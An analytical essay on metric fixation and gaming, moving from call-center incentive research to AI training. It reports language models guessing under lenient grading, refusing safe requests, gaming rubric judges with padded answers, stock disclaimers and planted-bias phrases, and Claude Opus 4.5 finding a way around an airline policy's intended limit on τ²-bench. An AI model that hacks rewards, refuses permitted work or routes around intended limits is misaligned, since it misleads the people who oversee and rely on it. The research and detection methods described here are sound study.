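Shifting effort toward scored tasks can help. Employers score greetings because they want greetings, and some workers would skip an identity check that protects the caller if it weren't scored. The shift does harm when the work that workers drop is worth more than the work they add.

### Why a good measure can make work worse

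The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain, among other things, why firms often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentive pay.

Suppose a worker has two tasks. The employer can measure the first, following the script, but not the second, finding out what is wrong. The worker spends t₁ minutes on the script and t₂ on the problem. A minute of either is equally tiring, so the cost to the worker, C, depends only on the total. The employer pays a fixed wage w plus a bonus b for each minute of script. The worker then chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

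w + b·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to favor either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage will still do some work willingly, because some activity is more pleasant than none. The employer can therefore get a sensible division of time by asking for it.

With a bonus, each minute the worker moves from the problem to the script earns them b more and is no more or less tiring, so they end up spending no time on the problem. Any bonus above zero has this effect. A larger one increases total effort, but all of it goes into the script. If a call without a solution is worth nothing to the employer, the best bonus is zero, however precisely the employer can measure the script.

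Two of the assumptions are too strong. Many workers care whether the caller gets help, and the tenth minute of reading from a script is more tedious than the first. Either fact is enough to keep real workers from shifting all their effort to the rewarded task. Rewarding one task can even increase effort on the other if the tasks help each other, as when checking a caller's identity brings up an account history that explains the fault. But when the tasks compete for the same minutes, rewarding one takes effort away from the other.

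The model suggests some remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for what is easy to measure, as C&P Telephone did with its call counts. It can look for a measure of the neglected task, even a rough one. Or it can divide the work, so that the privacy notice is played from a recording and the worker deals only with the problem.

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) analyzes the more general case of pay based on a measure that differs from the employer's real objective. He shows that such a measure generally gives the wrong incentives, even when workers don't mind risk. The quality of the incentives depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the objective, and by similar amounts. Economists had often explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk, since a bonus that depends partly on luck makes pay uncertain.

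This is a stricter requirement than validity. Conscientious workers may both follow the script and solve problems, so that scores correlate well with service across a call center even though reading the script doesn't solve problems. An employer who sees the correlation and ties a bonus to the score may then get more script and fewer solutions, because the bonus rewards following the script without making workers more conscientious.

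### A six-minute call

The hypothetical scorecard from the first section shows how large the effect can be. It has ten scripted items worth 6 points each and "problem resolved" worth 40. Suppose a call lasts six minutes, each scripted item takes 12 seconds, and each minute spent on the problem adds 15 percentage points to the chance of solving it. The software credits "problem resolved" whenever the worker says so. The worker proposes a fix on every call and sincerely believes it will work, but some of the fixes fail after the caller hangs up.

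A worker who skips the script has six minutes to work on the problem and solves it 90% of the time. Each scripted item takes 12 seconds of that time, lowers the chance of solving the problem by 3 percentage points, and raises the worker's score by 6 points.

| Scripted items completed | Minutes left for the problem | Score | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 70 | 75% |
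| 10 | 4 | 100 | 60% |

Full compliance increases the score from 40 to 100, while the share of callers whose problems go unsolved rises from one in ten to four in ten. A manager who sees only the scores will think service has greatly improved.

Checking whether the problem was really solved, perhaps by calling customers back, doesn't help much here. With perfect checking, the item for solving the problem earns 40 points times the chance of success, so the expected score is 36 with no script and 60 + 24 = 84 with all of it. Each scripted item still adds 6 points and now takes away only 1.2 (3% of 40), so the worker should still follow the whole script to maximize the score.

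The trouble comes from the weights. "Problem resolved" would have to be worth 200 points, or 77% of a new total of 260, for a 3-percentage-point drop in the chance of success to cancel out the points earned from a scripted item. Few people writing a scorecard would choose that number by instinct, because it depends on how long each item takes and what else the agent could do in that time, which a list of desirable behaviors doesn't show.

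A limit on handle time makes a long scorecard more harmful than it would be alone. If calls could last eight minutes instead of six, a worker could complete the script and still spend six minutes on the problem, but this would take a third more staff time. Deleting the less useful scorecard items would also help. Verifying the customer's identity is probably worth a 3-point drop in solved problems, but saying the customer's name probably isn't.

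### What monitored workers think counts

To show metric fixation in a workplace, a researcher has to show that effort moved to what is scored and that something unscored got worse. Most field studies establish less, because they only ask workers what they think their managers value.

The best-known result comes from Grant, Higgins and Irving, who in 1988 surveyed monitored and unmonitored employees of the same firm. According to Bhave, they asked which attribute mattered most in employees' performance evaluations. Of the monitored employees, 80% named the quantity they produced, while 85% of the unmonitored employees named the quality of their work.

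That is a very large difference, and it can't come from differences between companies. It could partly come from differences between jobs, since a firm is likely to monitor the jobs in which volume matters most and is easiest to count. The employees may also have been right about how the firm judged them. Alder (2005), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Motivation*, cites the study as finding that monitoring can degrade what customers receive, but the survey percentages don't show that. As Bhave points out, such answers suggest where employees' attention goes but give little information about whether their work changed.

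*Computerized performance monitoring systems* (Irving, Higgins and Safayeni, 1986) compared 50 clerical workers in two organizations that used computerized monitoring with 94 in similar jobs at three organizations that didn't. The monitored workers thought that managers gave too much weight to quantity and too little to quality. But monitoring was also associated with a perception that assessments were more accurate and complete. These views are compatible, because a computer can count forms or calls without error, and a manager with an exact count may rely on it more than on a vague impression of quality.

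*Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres* (Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues, 2002) compared nine kinds of work at two sites, one at an established financial company and the other at a fast-growing outsourcing firm. Some of the work was routine and driven by volume, while in other work operators had more discretion and managers put more emphasis on service. Even so, the larger number of operators described their work as driven by quantity, mainly because targets were everywhere.

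Taylor and colleagues also found that managers increasingly used targets to assess and shape the quality of conversations. Measuring a neglected task in this way works only as far as the new target covers what callers need. A target for using the customer's name, for example, adds another 12 seconds to the script but doesn't measure whether the caller's problem was solved.

### What happens to the work

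One study of telephone work, *Office Productivity in Computerized Settings* (Chalykoff and Nohria, 1998), did have figures for results. It examined 20 offices in which the US Internal Revenue Service collected overdue taxes by telephone, all doing the same work with the same equipment. The 21 months of records from each office included the average time an employee spent on a call, calls made and received per hour, and cases closed per hour.

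Managers disagreed about which number to push. One said that the emphasis changed every week, and that closed cases fell drastically when the office cut outgoing calls to keep up with incoming ones. Another had stopped stressing time per call. That manager's employees filled in the taxpayer's financial statement during the first conversation, which took longer but saved one or two later calls.

The records support the second manager's view. Chalykoff and Nohria estimated how the measures were related, holding staff experience, feedback and other factors constant. Their coefficients imply that an office whose calls were about three minutes shorter (one standard deviation) would handle about 7% more calls per hour but close only about 1% more cases, a difference that is probably too small to distinguish from zero. Offices closed clearly more cases when their staff had more experience or received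 more feedback on performance.

So a manager who cut call times would have seen activity rise while real output barely moved. This popular measure would have rewarded the wrong thing at the margin, which is Baker's condition for trouble. The evidence doesn't quite prove metric fixation, because the offices weren't part of an experiment and employees may have had short calls for reasons unrelated to pressure from managers, such as easier cases.

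Laboratory experiments can directly show effort moving from one task to another. In *Effects of supervisory monitoring on productivity and quality of performance*, participants had two tasks, and a supervisor periodically monitored one or both. When the monitoring appeared to focus on quantity, participants produced more on the monitored task but did less work, and worse work, on the unmonitored one. A second experiment varied how strongly the monitoring stressed quantity, and the effects were largest when the emphasis was explicit.

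This result matches the two-task model almost exactly, including the loss on the unmonitored task. In the second experiment, monitoring also lowered a combined measure of quantity and quality, which the researchers explained as participants trading accuracy for speed. Laboratory sessions lack things that might restrain a real worker, such as professional pride or an angry customer who calls back. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a call center.

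### Workers who kept up both

Other studies found that monitored workers can also attend to quality. Grant and Higgins surveyed 1,498 workers in 51 Canadian service organizations for *The Impact of Computerized Performance Monitoring on Service Work* (1991). They tested how the importance that workers attached to production and to service depended on which tasks the monitoring system measured, how often it measured them, whether it tracked individuals or groups, and who received the data. They concluded that monitoring may not raise production, and that where it does, it need not make service less important to workers.

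This is evidence against any claim that counting always drives out care. It comes from a much larger sample than the survey Grant and Higgins had published with Irving three years earlier, and covers many more employers. But it has the same weakness, since it measures workers' attitudes, and a worker who thinks service is very important may still have only four minutes left to provide it.

In a 1989 paper, Grant and Higgins found that workers who saw their jobs as mainly quantitative or routine complained less about monitoring than other workers did. *Work Related Monitoring* (2025), a set of notes on the research, reports this among several mixed results on satisfaction. The two-task model would predict this finding, because when nearly everything in a job can be counted, there is little uncounted work for the worker to neglect or regret neglecting.

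The same notes list Nebeker and Tatum (1993) among the studies in which monitored workers did well on both quantity and quality. Alder reports that Nebeker and Tatum divided database operators into six groups with different performance standards. Operators who knew about the recording and received feedback were more productive than those who were unmonitored or unaware of it. In a follow-up, the researchers made bonuses depend on beating the standard. Combining a bonus with an easy standard gave the best results for satisfaction and stress.

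An easy standard resembles the eight-minute call because a worker who can meet it with time to spare doesn't have to take time from other work. This is a reasonable explanation of why some monitored workers do both tasks well and others can't, but Nebeker and Tatum's follow-up didn't test it. Data entry also has fewer parts that monitoring misses than a conversation with an upset customer does.

Consequences seem to matter as well. George (1996), in *Computer-based monitoring*, studied five organizations that collected similar data on clerical workers in similar ways. No two used the data in the same way to evaluate people, and workers' ability to balance quantity against quality differed from site to site. George concluded that the presence of monitoring alone couldn't explain the differences, but that the choice of data used in evaluations and outside economic pressure helped explain them.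 In the model, b is zero when a number is recorded but has no consequences attached to it.

These findings are compatible with the experiments if metric fixation depends on conditions. It should be strongest where the score has consequences, time is short, and the score leaves out much of the job's value. Many call centers meet all three conditions. No study here measures how much service they lose as a result, so we can't reliably estimate the loss for the average call center.

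### What an AI model has to give up

An AI model may not have a limited supply of effort to divide, since it doesn't get tired and a developer can let it write a longer answer, but many of its choices exclude each other. A reply either states an answer or admits to not having one, and either provides what the user asked for or declines. If the score counts only one side of such a choice, training will push the model toward that side.

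Training also has no equivalent of the fixed wage under which Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker still does a reasonable amount of unrewarded work. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only according to its reward, and good habits from earlier training survive if they don't conflict with that reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which protects those habits to some extent. Rubric training that raised completeness and lowered accuracy raises the same concern, as does training on scored warmth, although these cases also involve gaming and emotional labor.

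### Rewarded guessing

Language models sometimes state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue that these errors first arise from the statistics of learning to predict text, and that ordinary grading helps them persist. Most of the popular tests they examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

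Under that rule, guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. A model with probability p of being right earns an average of p points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will outscore a model that says it doesn't know. A developer who trains on such a score, or uses it to choose which version of a model to release, favors models that guess.

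Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. With a penalty of k points, a guess earns on average

p − k·(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% likely.

OpenAI gave an example from its own models in a post accompanying the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model was slightly better by the usual measure, the share of correct answers. A penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

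Most users would surely prefer the second model, which gave two fewer correct answers per hundred but 49 fewer wrong ones. The example shows how misleading the usual measure can be. It doesn't show that grading caused the older model's guesses, since the two models differed in many other ways.

Guessing when a test rewards it mostly fits the definition of metric fixation. The score counts right answers, and the model does give more of them, but the harm comes from the wrong answers, which the score doesn't count. A lucky guess is closer to gaming, because it earns credit that the test-writer meant for knowledge.

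Some test designers have since changed the rule. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and deducts nothing for declining to answer. Only three of the models in its first round scored above zero. But a penalty in training can help only if the model's estimate of its own accuracy is roughly right. The penalty also has to be the right size, because if it is too large, the model does best by answering almost nothing.

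### Needless refusals

Safety training has produced that opposite error. Developers want models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. If a grader checks only whether a reply contains anything harmful, a refusal always gets full marks, even when the person had a good reason to ask, while any other reply risks losing marks.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues measured this problem in *XSTest* (2023) with 250 safe questions that look like unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38% of them outright. Outright refusals fell to 14% when the researchers removed the safety instructions that Meta supplied with the model, so training wasn't the only cause.

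OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change in how the company trains its models. Previously, it trained them to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. That works for openly malicious requests, but many questions have both good and bad uses, and the model can't tell who is asking. The new method instead scores the reply for safety and helpfulness, and multiplies the two scores to get the reward. The model can also earn a helpfulness score by explaining why it can't go further and offering a safe alternative.

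Suppose someone asks how much current it takes to set off a firework. Three possible replies might get the following hypothetical scores between 0 and 1.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice and a pointer to the manufacturer's manual | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Exact wiring instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A grader that looked only at safety would give the first two replies the same mark, so training would not favor the useful one. OpenAI used the new method in GPT-5 and reported that the method made models more helpful and safer, especially on questions with both good and bad uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The company was evaluating its own product, and GPT-5 differs from its predecessor in many other ways. But OpenAI also found the improvement in controlled experiments, so the change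 in scoring is a likely cause.

Multiplying marks doesn't always prevent metric fixation. On the six-minute call, multiplying the share of the script completed by the chance of solving the problem gives 0.60 for the full script, about 0.38 for half of it and zero for none, so the worker still scores highest by reading out all ten items. Multiplication helped with refusals because a reply can often be both safe and useful, whereas the worker must spend any given 12 seconds on either the script or the problem.

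## Gaming: earning credit without doing what was meant

Gaming means earning credit for an item without delivering what it was meant to secure, and it varies in severity. The mildest form is empty recital, in which the worker says the required words in a way that does nothing for the caller, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" in a flat voice. A worse form is arranging the call so that the scorer credits an item. Suppose a call center counts a problem as solved if the caller doesn't ring back within seven days. A worker who tells every caller to "give it a good week" before ringing again will have an excellent record whether or not the fixes work. The worst form is falsifying the record, for example by logging a sale to someone who never picked up the phone.

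Gaming differs from metric fixation in that the person who wrote the item would take back the credit if they knew everything, including what was on the recording, the caller's side of the story and what happened the next day. On the six-minute call in the previous section, the worker who completes all ten scripted items isn't gaming. The person who wrote the script may regret making it so long, but can't deny that the worker followed it. Reading a privacy notice too fast to follow is gaming, because the same person would take back the credit.

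Scorers also make mistakes, so the definition needs a second condition, which is that the behavior occurs because it earns credit. A worker who wrongly believes that a fix will work may get credit that the author would take back, but this isn't gaming. People who game a score usually intend to. A model in training needs no intention, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earned credit more likely. If a judge keeps rewarding an empty phrase, the model will use it more often, even if it has never seen the rubric.

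Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. The term covers both gaming and metric fixation.

### Sales that never happened

The best-known case of gaming in a call center comes from Ireland. *Workplace resistance in an Irish call centre* (Mulholland, 2004) describes how workers informally resisted their working conditions, and traces the conflict to pay, productivity and the growing intensity of the work. The workers called their methods slamming, scamming, smoking and leaving. Only slamming was gaming, since scamming and smoking were ways of avoiding work and leaving meant quitting.

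*Call Centre Vocabulary* (Karlsson, 2012) summarizes how slamming worked. Bonuses were an important part of the workers' earnings. When sales were slow and they reached only answering machines, some workers pretended to talk to a customer and then logged a sale. One worker defended this because, in their view, the employer had cheated first. The worker said the employer had promised £5 an hour, rising to £6, plus bonuses, but pay never went above £4.50 because managers could always find some way a worker had fallen short.

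Testimony like this shows that workers faked sales, but not how many did or how often. It also can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the grievance, because these workers had both.

Woodcock (2019), in *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’*, looked for the same practices while working undercover in a call center that sold insurance. Financial regulations applied to every sale, so the company recorded each successful call and its quality team checked the recording, which made faking a sale impossible.

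The workers still talked about ways to boost their figures. One idea was to sign up friends, collect the bonus, and have the friends cancel before the first payment. Supervisors also kept warning staff not to win sales by telling customers they could always cancel later. In both schemes the recording would contain a real person agreeing to buy, so a checker who heard only the call might well approve it. Strict checking had ruled out false records, but it hadn't ruled out sales arranged in these ways. Woodcock doesn't report that anyone carried out the plan with friends, but has no doubt that a reliable way of faking sales would have been popular.

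Workers gamed the counters on their computers that timed their breaks, which could last up to 15 minutes. The smoking area and the break room were on opposite sides of the floor, so workers stopped at their desks on the way from one to the other, logged in and out to reset the counter, and continued their break. A supervisor who checked the screen would see a short break.

### Phone numbers that nobody called

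An experiment can show whether a pay scheme causes such behavior. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) hired 81 people in Chicago for one two-and-a-half-hour shift to phone people and ask for charity donations. The callers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, recorded attempts to reach 6,573 potential donors.

Each caller's list alternated two "cold" contacts, taken from telephone directories, with one "warm" contact, who had recently given to the charity. Callers reported pledges from 7.1% of the warm contacts and 0.6% of the cold ones. They were told that finding new donors mattered as much as raising money, and that they must work through the list in order. After each call they ticked a box for the outcome, such as "no answer" or "wrong number".

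A caller who wanted more pledges could therefore skip the cold numbers and tick a box as if they had called. The researchers detected this by comparing the ticked boxes with the phones' dialing records after the shift. They called a false mark sabotage if it left the number for the next caller to try, because competitive pay made that person a rival. Other false marks, such as "wrong number", removed the contact from the list, so the charity lost a possible new donor.

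The researchers randomly assigned applicants to different pay schemes, and callers learned their pay only on arrival. The percentages below are the shares of callers who did each thing at least once.

| Hourly pay | Callers | Any false mark on a skipped cold number | Left it for the next caller | Removed it from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 16 | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| $8, or $16 for the caller in each pair who raised more | 16 | 94% | 63% | 69% |
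| $16, or $24 for the caller in each pair who raised more | 32 | 69% | 47% | 50% |

Competitive pay almost doubled the share of callers who made a false mark. Each of these groups had only 16 people, but the rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The evidence for a rise in sabotage alone is weaker (p = 0.077). The move to warm numbers is metric fixation, since the bonus depended on pledges rather than new donors. The false marks are gaming, because callers used them to claim credit for calls that nobody made.

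Half of the callers on fixed pay also made false marks, though doing so earned them no extra money. Some may just have ticked the wrong box, as Flory and colleagues acknowledge. The average caller handled about 53 cold contacts. If everyone mismarked 1.3% of them, half the callers would have at least one false mark. For that share to reach 94%, the rate would have to rise to about 5%. So competition may have made false marks much more common while the average caller still marked most of the list honestly.

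The third group was paid more than the job advertisement had promised, and the instructions pointed this out. The bonus for beating a rival was still $8 an hour, but fewer callers made false marks (p = 0.052). Flory and colleagues attribute the difference to gratitude, which seems reasonable, although the design can't separate the effect of the surprise from that of the higher pay. Callers in this group also brought in more money, and 53% of them secured at least one actual donation, compared with 12.5% of those on fixed pay. Competition without the raise did not clearly increase actual donations.

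The callers rarely cheated in the most profitable ways. They could have crossed off warm contacts they hadn't reached, to keep them from a rival, but did so in only 0.6% of 3,301 opportunities. They could also have invented pledges, which counted directly toward the bonus, but competition did not clearly increase the number of pledges that failed to turn into donations. But only about a third of all pledges led to a donation, so a few invented ones would have been hard to notice. A later section covers an experiment that varied how often an employer checked for false pledges.

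These callers had the motive and the opportunity to do what the Irish workers did, but apparently didn't. They were raising money for a charity on a single evening, and the employer had no history of breaking promises to them. Either difference could explain why they held back, but nobody has tested which one does. The experiment does show that a change in the pay scheme can by itself make more people falsify records.

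### Credits that a better judge rejects

The same question arises when developers use rubric points as a model's training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions and on science questions, each once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The panel of three leading models described earlier scored the same responses only to measure the results, not to train the model.

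Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions and looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly started to give credit. They then calculated the share of this new credit that the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points, and all three panel models mark criteria worth 40 of those points as unmet. The false-credit rate is then 40%. Credit counts as genuine if even one panel model agrees with the judge, so the measure is more likely to understate false credit than to exaggerate it.

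With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. The researchers repeated the medical run with models two and about four times the size. The larger models showed more genuine improvement, but the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A careless judge will give some false credit to any set of responses, so the starting level of 39% isn't evidence of gaming. The rise is more informative, but it could have an innocent cause. If the model runs out of genuine improvements, the judge's random mistakes will make up a larger share of the new credit. Random mistakes would not keep raising the total score, though, because the judge would withdraw about as many false credits as it added. The weak judge's total kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, so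 the model must have been moving toward responses that this judge overrated.

Results were similar on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 0.214 before training. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 by step 200, but it then fell to 0.277. Training with the strong judge raised it to 0.316 by step 450. The weakly judged model still scored higher than the untrained one, so gaming had reduced the gains from training but not eliminated them.

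Strong judging kept false credit down but didn't stop it. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credit in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The researchers collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and sorted them into three kinds of error. The call-center examples below are hypothetical.

| The judge's error | Share | What it would look like on a call |
|---|---|---|
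| Gives full credit when the response meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The item requires the worker to verify the caller's name and address. The worker verifies only the name. |
| Treats something as stated when the response at most implied it | 34.6% | The item requires a warning that the repair will be late. The worker says "we're very busy this week". |
| Accepts something on roughly the right topic | 29.4% | The item requires the deadline for a refund. The worker talks about refunds in general. |

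The most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was checking one of two required elements and ignoring the other. The instructions told every judge to give credit only if the response met all parts of a criterion, so telling a judge to be strict is not enough. Splitting such criteria in two should help more, though these runs didn't test it.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors hardly differed between judges or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics, not from a particular model's blind spots. A language model wrote the explanation for each error, and another sorted them, so the similar mix may partly reflect how these models describe mistakes.

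All three errors favor a response that mentions everything but makes few definite claims, much as a worker might bring up the refund policy, the delay and the account details without giving the caller any of the facts. The model arrived at this empty recital without reading the rubric.

A developer who can't afford a better judge may still be able to detect the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely the same model was to produce those answers from the question alone:

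gap = average of [log p(answer, given the question) − log p(answer, given the question and the rubric)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, and the average is per token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer tracking the gap could have stopped training there. The judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it would not have shown when to stop.

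### A good judge with a lopsided rubric

The panel's verdict on each criterion exposes gaming but not metric fixation, since a response can meet every criterion and still be bad. To measure metric fixation too, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare responses from before and after training, rating each from 1 to 7 without using a rubric. They did this for the medical model trained with the strong judge, where false credit was relatively rare.

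Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%.

| Quality rated without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

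The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the response to be correct or to avoid a fault. Rubric writers tend to favor inclusion criteria because they can easily list what a good answer should mention, but can almost never list every way it could be wrong. After training, the model's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. It met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

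Most of this is metric fixation. If a criterion requires a fact about plasma volume in pregnancy and the answer states it, whoever wrote it would give the credit, even if the rest of the answer were bloated and full of errors. Disclaimers are harder to classify. Criteria for safety advice, such as to see a doctor before acting, showed the largest gain of any type, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A physician who wrote such a criterion might well refuse credit for a stock sentence at the end of every reply. In that case the sentence would be gaming, even though the panel accepted it. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that stock disclaimers can satisfy these criteria, but they didn't measure how many of the added disclaimers were stock phrases.

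Comparing the four runs shows roughly how much harm came from the judge's mistakes and how much from the rubric. With the weak judge, overall ratings given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, they fell by 0.95 and 0.31. Better judging therefore prevented more than half of the drop in medicine and about four fifths in science. Most of the remaining drop probably came from the rubric, though the strong judge's mistakes must have contributed something.

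The size of these declines depends on what the judges were looking for. Even the judges without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts heavily against the style that training had produced. On HealthBench questions, judges without a rubric marked the trained model down by only 0.24 points overall. The direction of the effect seems solid, since all three judges agreed on it. The exact numbers are less reliable because the researchers ran each setup only once and no doctors rated the answers.

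A better judge alone would not have been enough in these runs. Mahmoud and colleagues propose giving more weight to faults, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric during training (covered in a later section).

### Judges with planted preferences

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a model has learned to exploit, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one known bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each response against its rubric. A second judge looked only for a particular feature and added a bonus if it was there:

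reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the feature, 0 if not)

The features were set words or phrases (such as "empower" or a closing line that began "feel free"), a friendly tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. No rubric author would choose to reward any of these, so any bonus for them is clearly undeserved credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with each bias on two tasks: following instructions and answering health questions.

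The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step where both the average bonus was substantial and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these conditions and used the most frequent result. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Planted preference | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
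|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Set phrases | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Set phrases | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Friendly tone | Following instructions | Did not begin | – |
| Three-part format | Health questions | Did not begin | – |

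Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how strongly each feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps. They measure this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the feature appearing in a good response by the odds of it appearing in a poor one, so a value of 1 means it is equally common in both. Self-praise had an odds ratio of about 0.55, meaning it was more common in poor responses. Training on the rubric score therefore discouraged self-praise while the bonus encouraged it, and the model took far longer to adopt it. A friendly closing line did no harm to a health answer, so the rubric score did not discourage it.

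Within each task, a lower ratio always went with a later start, but there were only six runs. A simpler factor may matter as much. Training can't reward a feature until some response happens to contain it. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why the model didn't exploit two of the biases. It rarely wished people well when following instructions, and rarely wrote health advice in the required format. With longer training, it might have found both.

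Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The three-part format spread more slowly, and it was also the hardest feature for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising or lowering the bonus didn't change how fast the format spread.

The exploited biases hurt the model's performance, and self-praise left it worse than before training. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with no planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The set phrases and the friendly tone did less harm on HealthBench, where the model still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2.

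A bonus of 0.5 is very large when a perfect rubric score is 1, and few real judges would add that much for a compliment. The biases took hold in the same order with a bonus of 0.3, but weaker biases might take much longer to matter, or never matter. The experiment is most useful for showing which kinds of gaming to expect early. These are easy habits that fit in with otherwise good work, and they are also the ones readers are least likely to notice.

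Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to work out from the training logs when the gaming began, without telling it which bias they had planted. The agent compared responses from early and late in training, guessed at a shortcut, and traced when it had become common. In all six runs, its estimate fell inside the reference range or within six steps of it, and each run cost about five cents. Simpler monitors, which judged each sampled step separately, missed three of the six. A single reply that ends "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when nearly every reply ends that way. But all six runs contained gaming, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without it.

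### A permitted way around a rule

In all these cases, it is fairly obvious what the item's author wanted. The definition is harder to apply when someone follows every written rule and reaches a result the author didn't expect.

Supervisors at Woodcock's call center used to let workers go home early once they had met their sales targets. Management then discovered that workers were logged in for only 79% of their paid time, and ruled that nobody could leave before the last half hour. Supervisors responded by taking successful workers off the phones until then for "training", which consisted of games. They broke no rule, but management had made clear that it wanted people on the phones and would not have counted the games as training. This was a clear case of gaming, even if the supervisors were right that time off motivated people to sell.

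*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar case. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's agent and had to follow a written policy. A customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbade. The expected response was a refusal. But the policy also let customers with any class of ticket pay to change cabin, and let those with better tickets change their flights. The model offered to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights.

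The test marked this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution legitimate but conceded that finding a way around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other settings.

The model did not game the test, because it earned no credit. It would have earned full marks from a scorer that checked each step against the policy and added points if the customer got the new flight. Whether it deserved those marks would depend on why the airline had the rule.

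The airline may only want people to pay for flexibility, in which case the customer has done what it wanted. Or it may want people to decide when they book. Suppose flexibility costs $50 and ten travelers want it, but only one will need to change a flight. The airline collects $500 if all ten have to choose at booking, but $50 if they can buy the cheap ticket and upgrade only when their plans change. An airline that depends on customers choosing at booking would regard the model's solution as a loophole and close it.

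The model took every step in the open, but that doesn't show it would deserve the credit. A judge can also see all of a response padded with stock disclaimers and still overrate it. The test's expected answer doesn't settle the question either, because the test writers may have meant to rule out the upgrade or may never have thought of it. The written policy is consistent with both purposes, so only someone who knows what the airline wanted could say whether the credit would be deserved.

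## Whether misconduct spreads beyond the scored task

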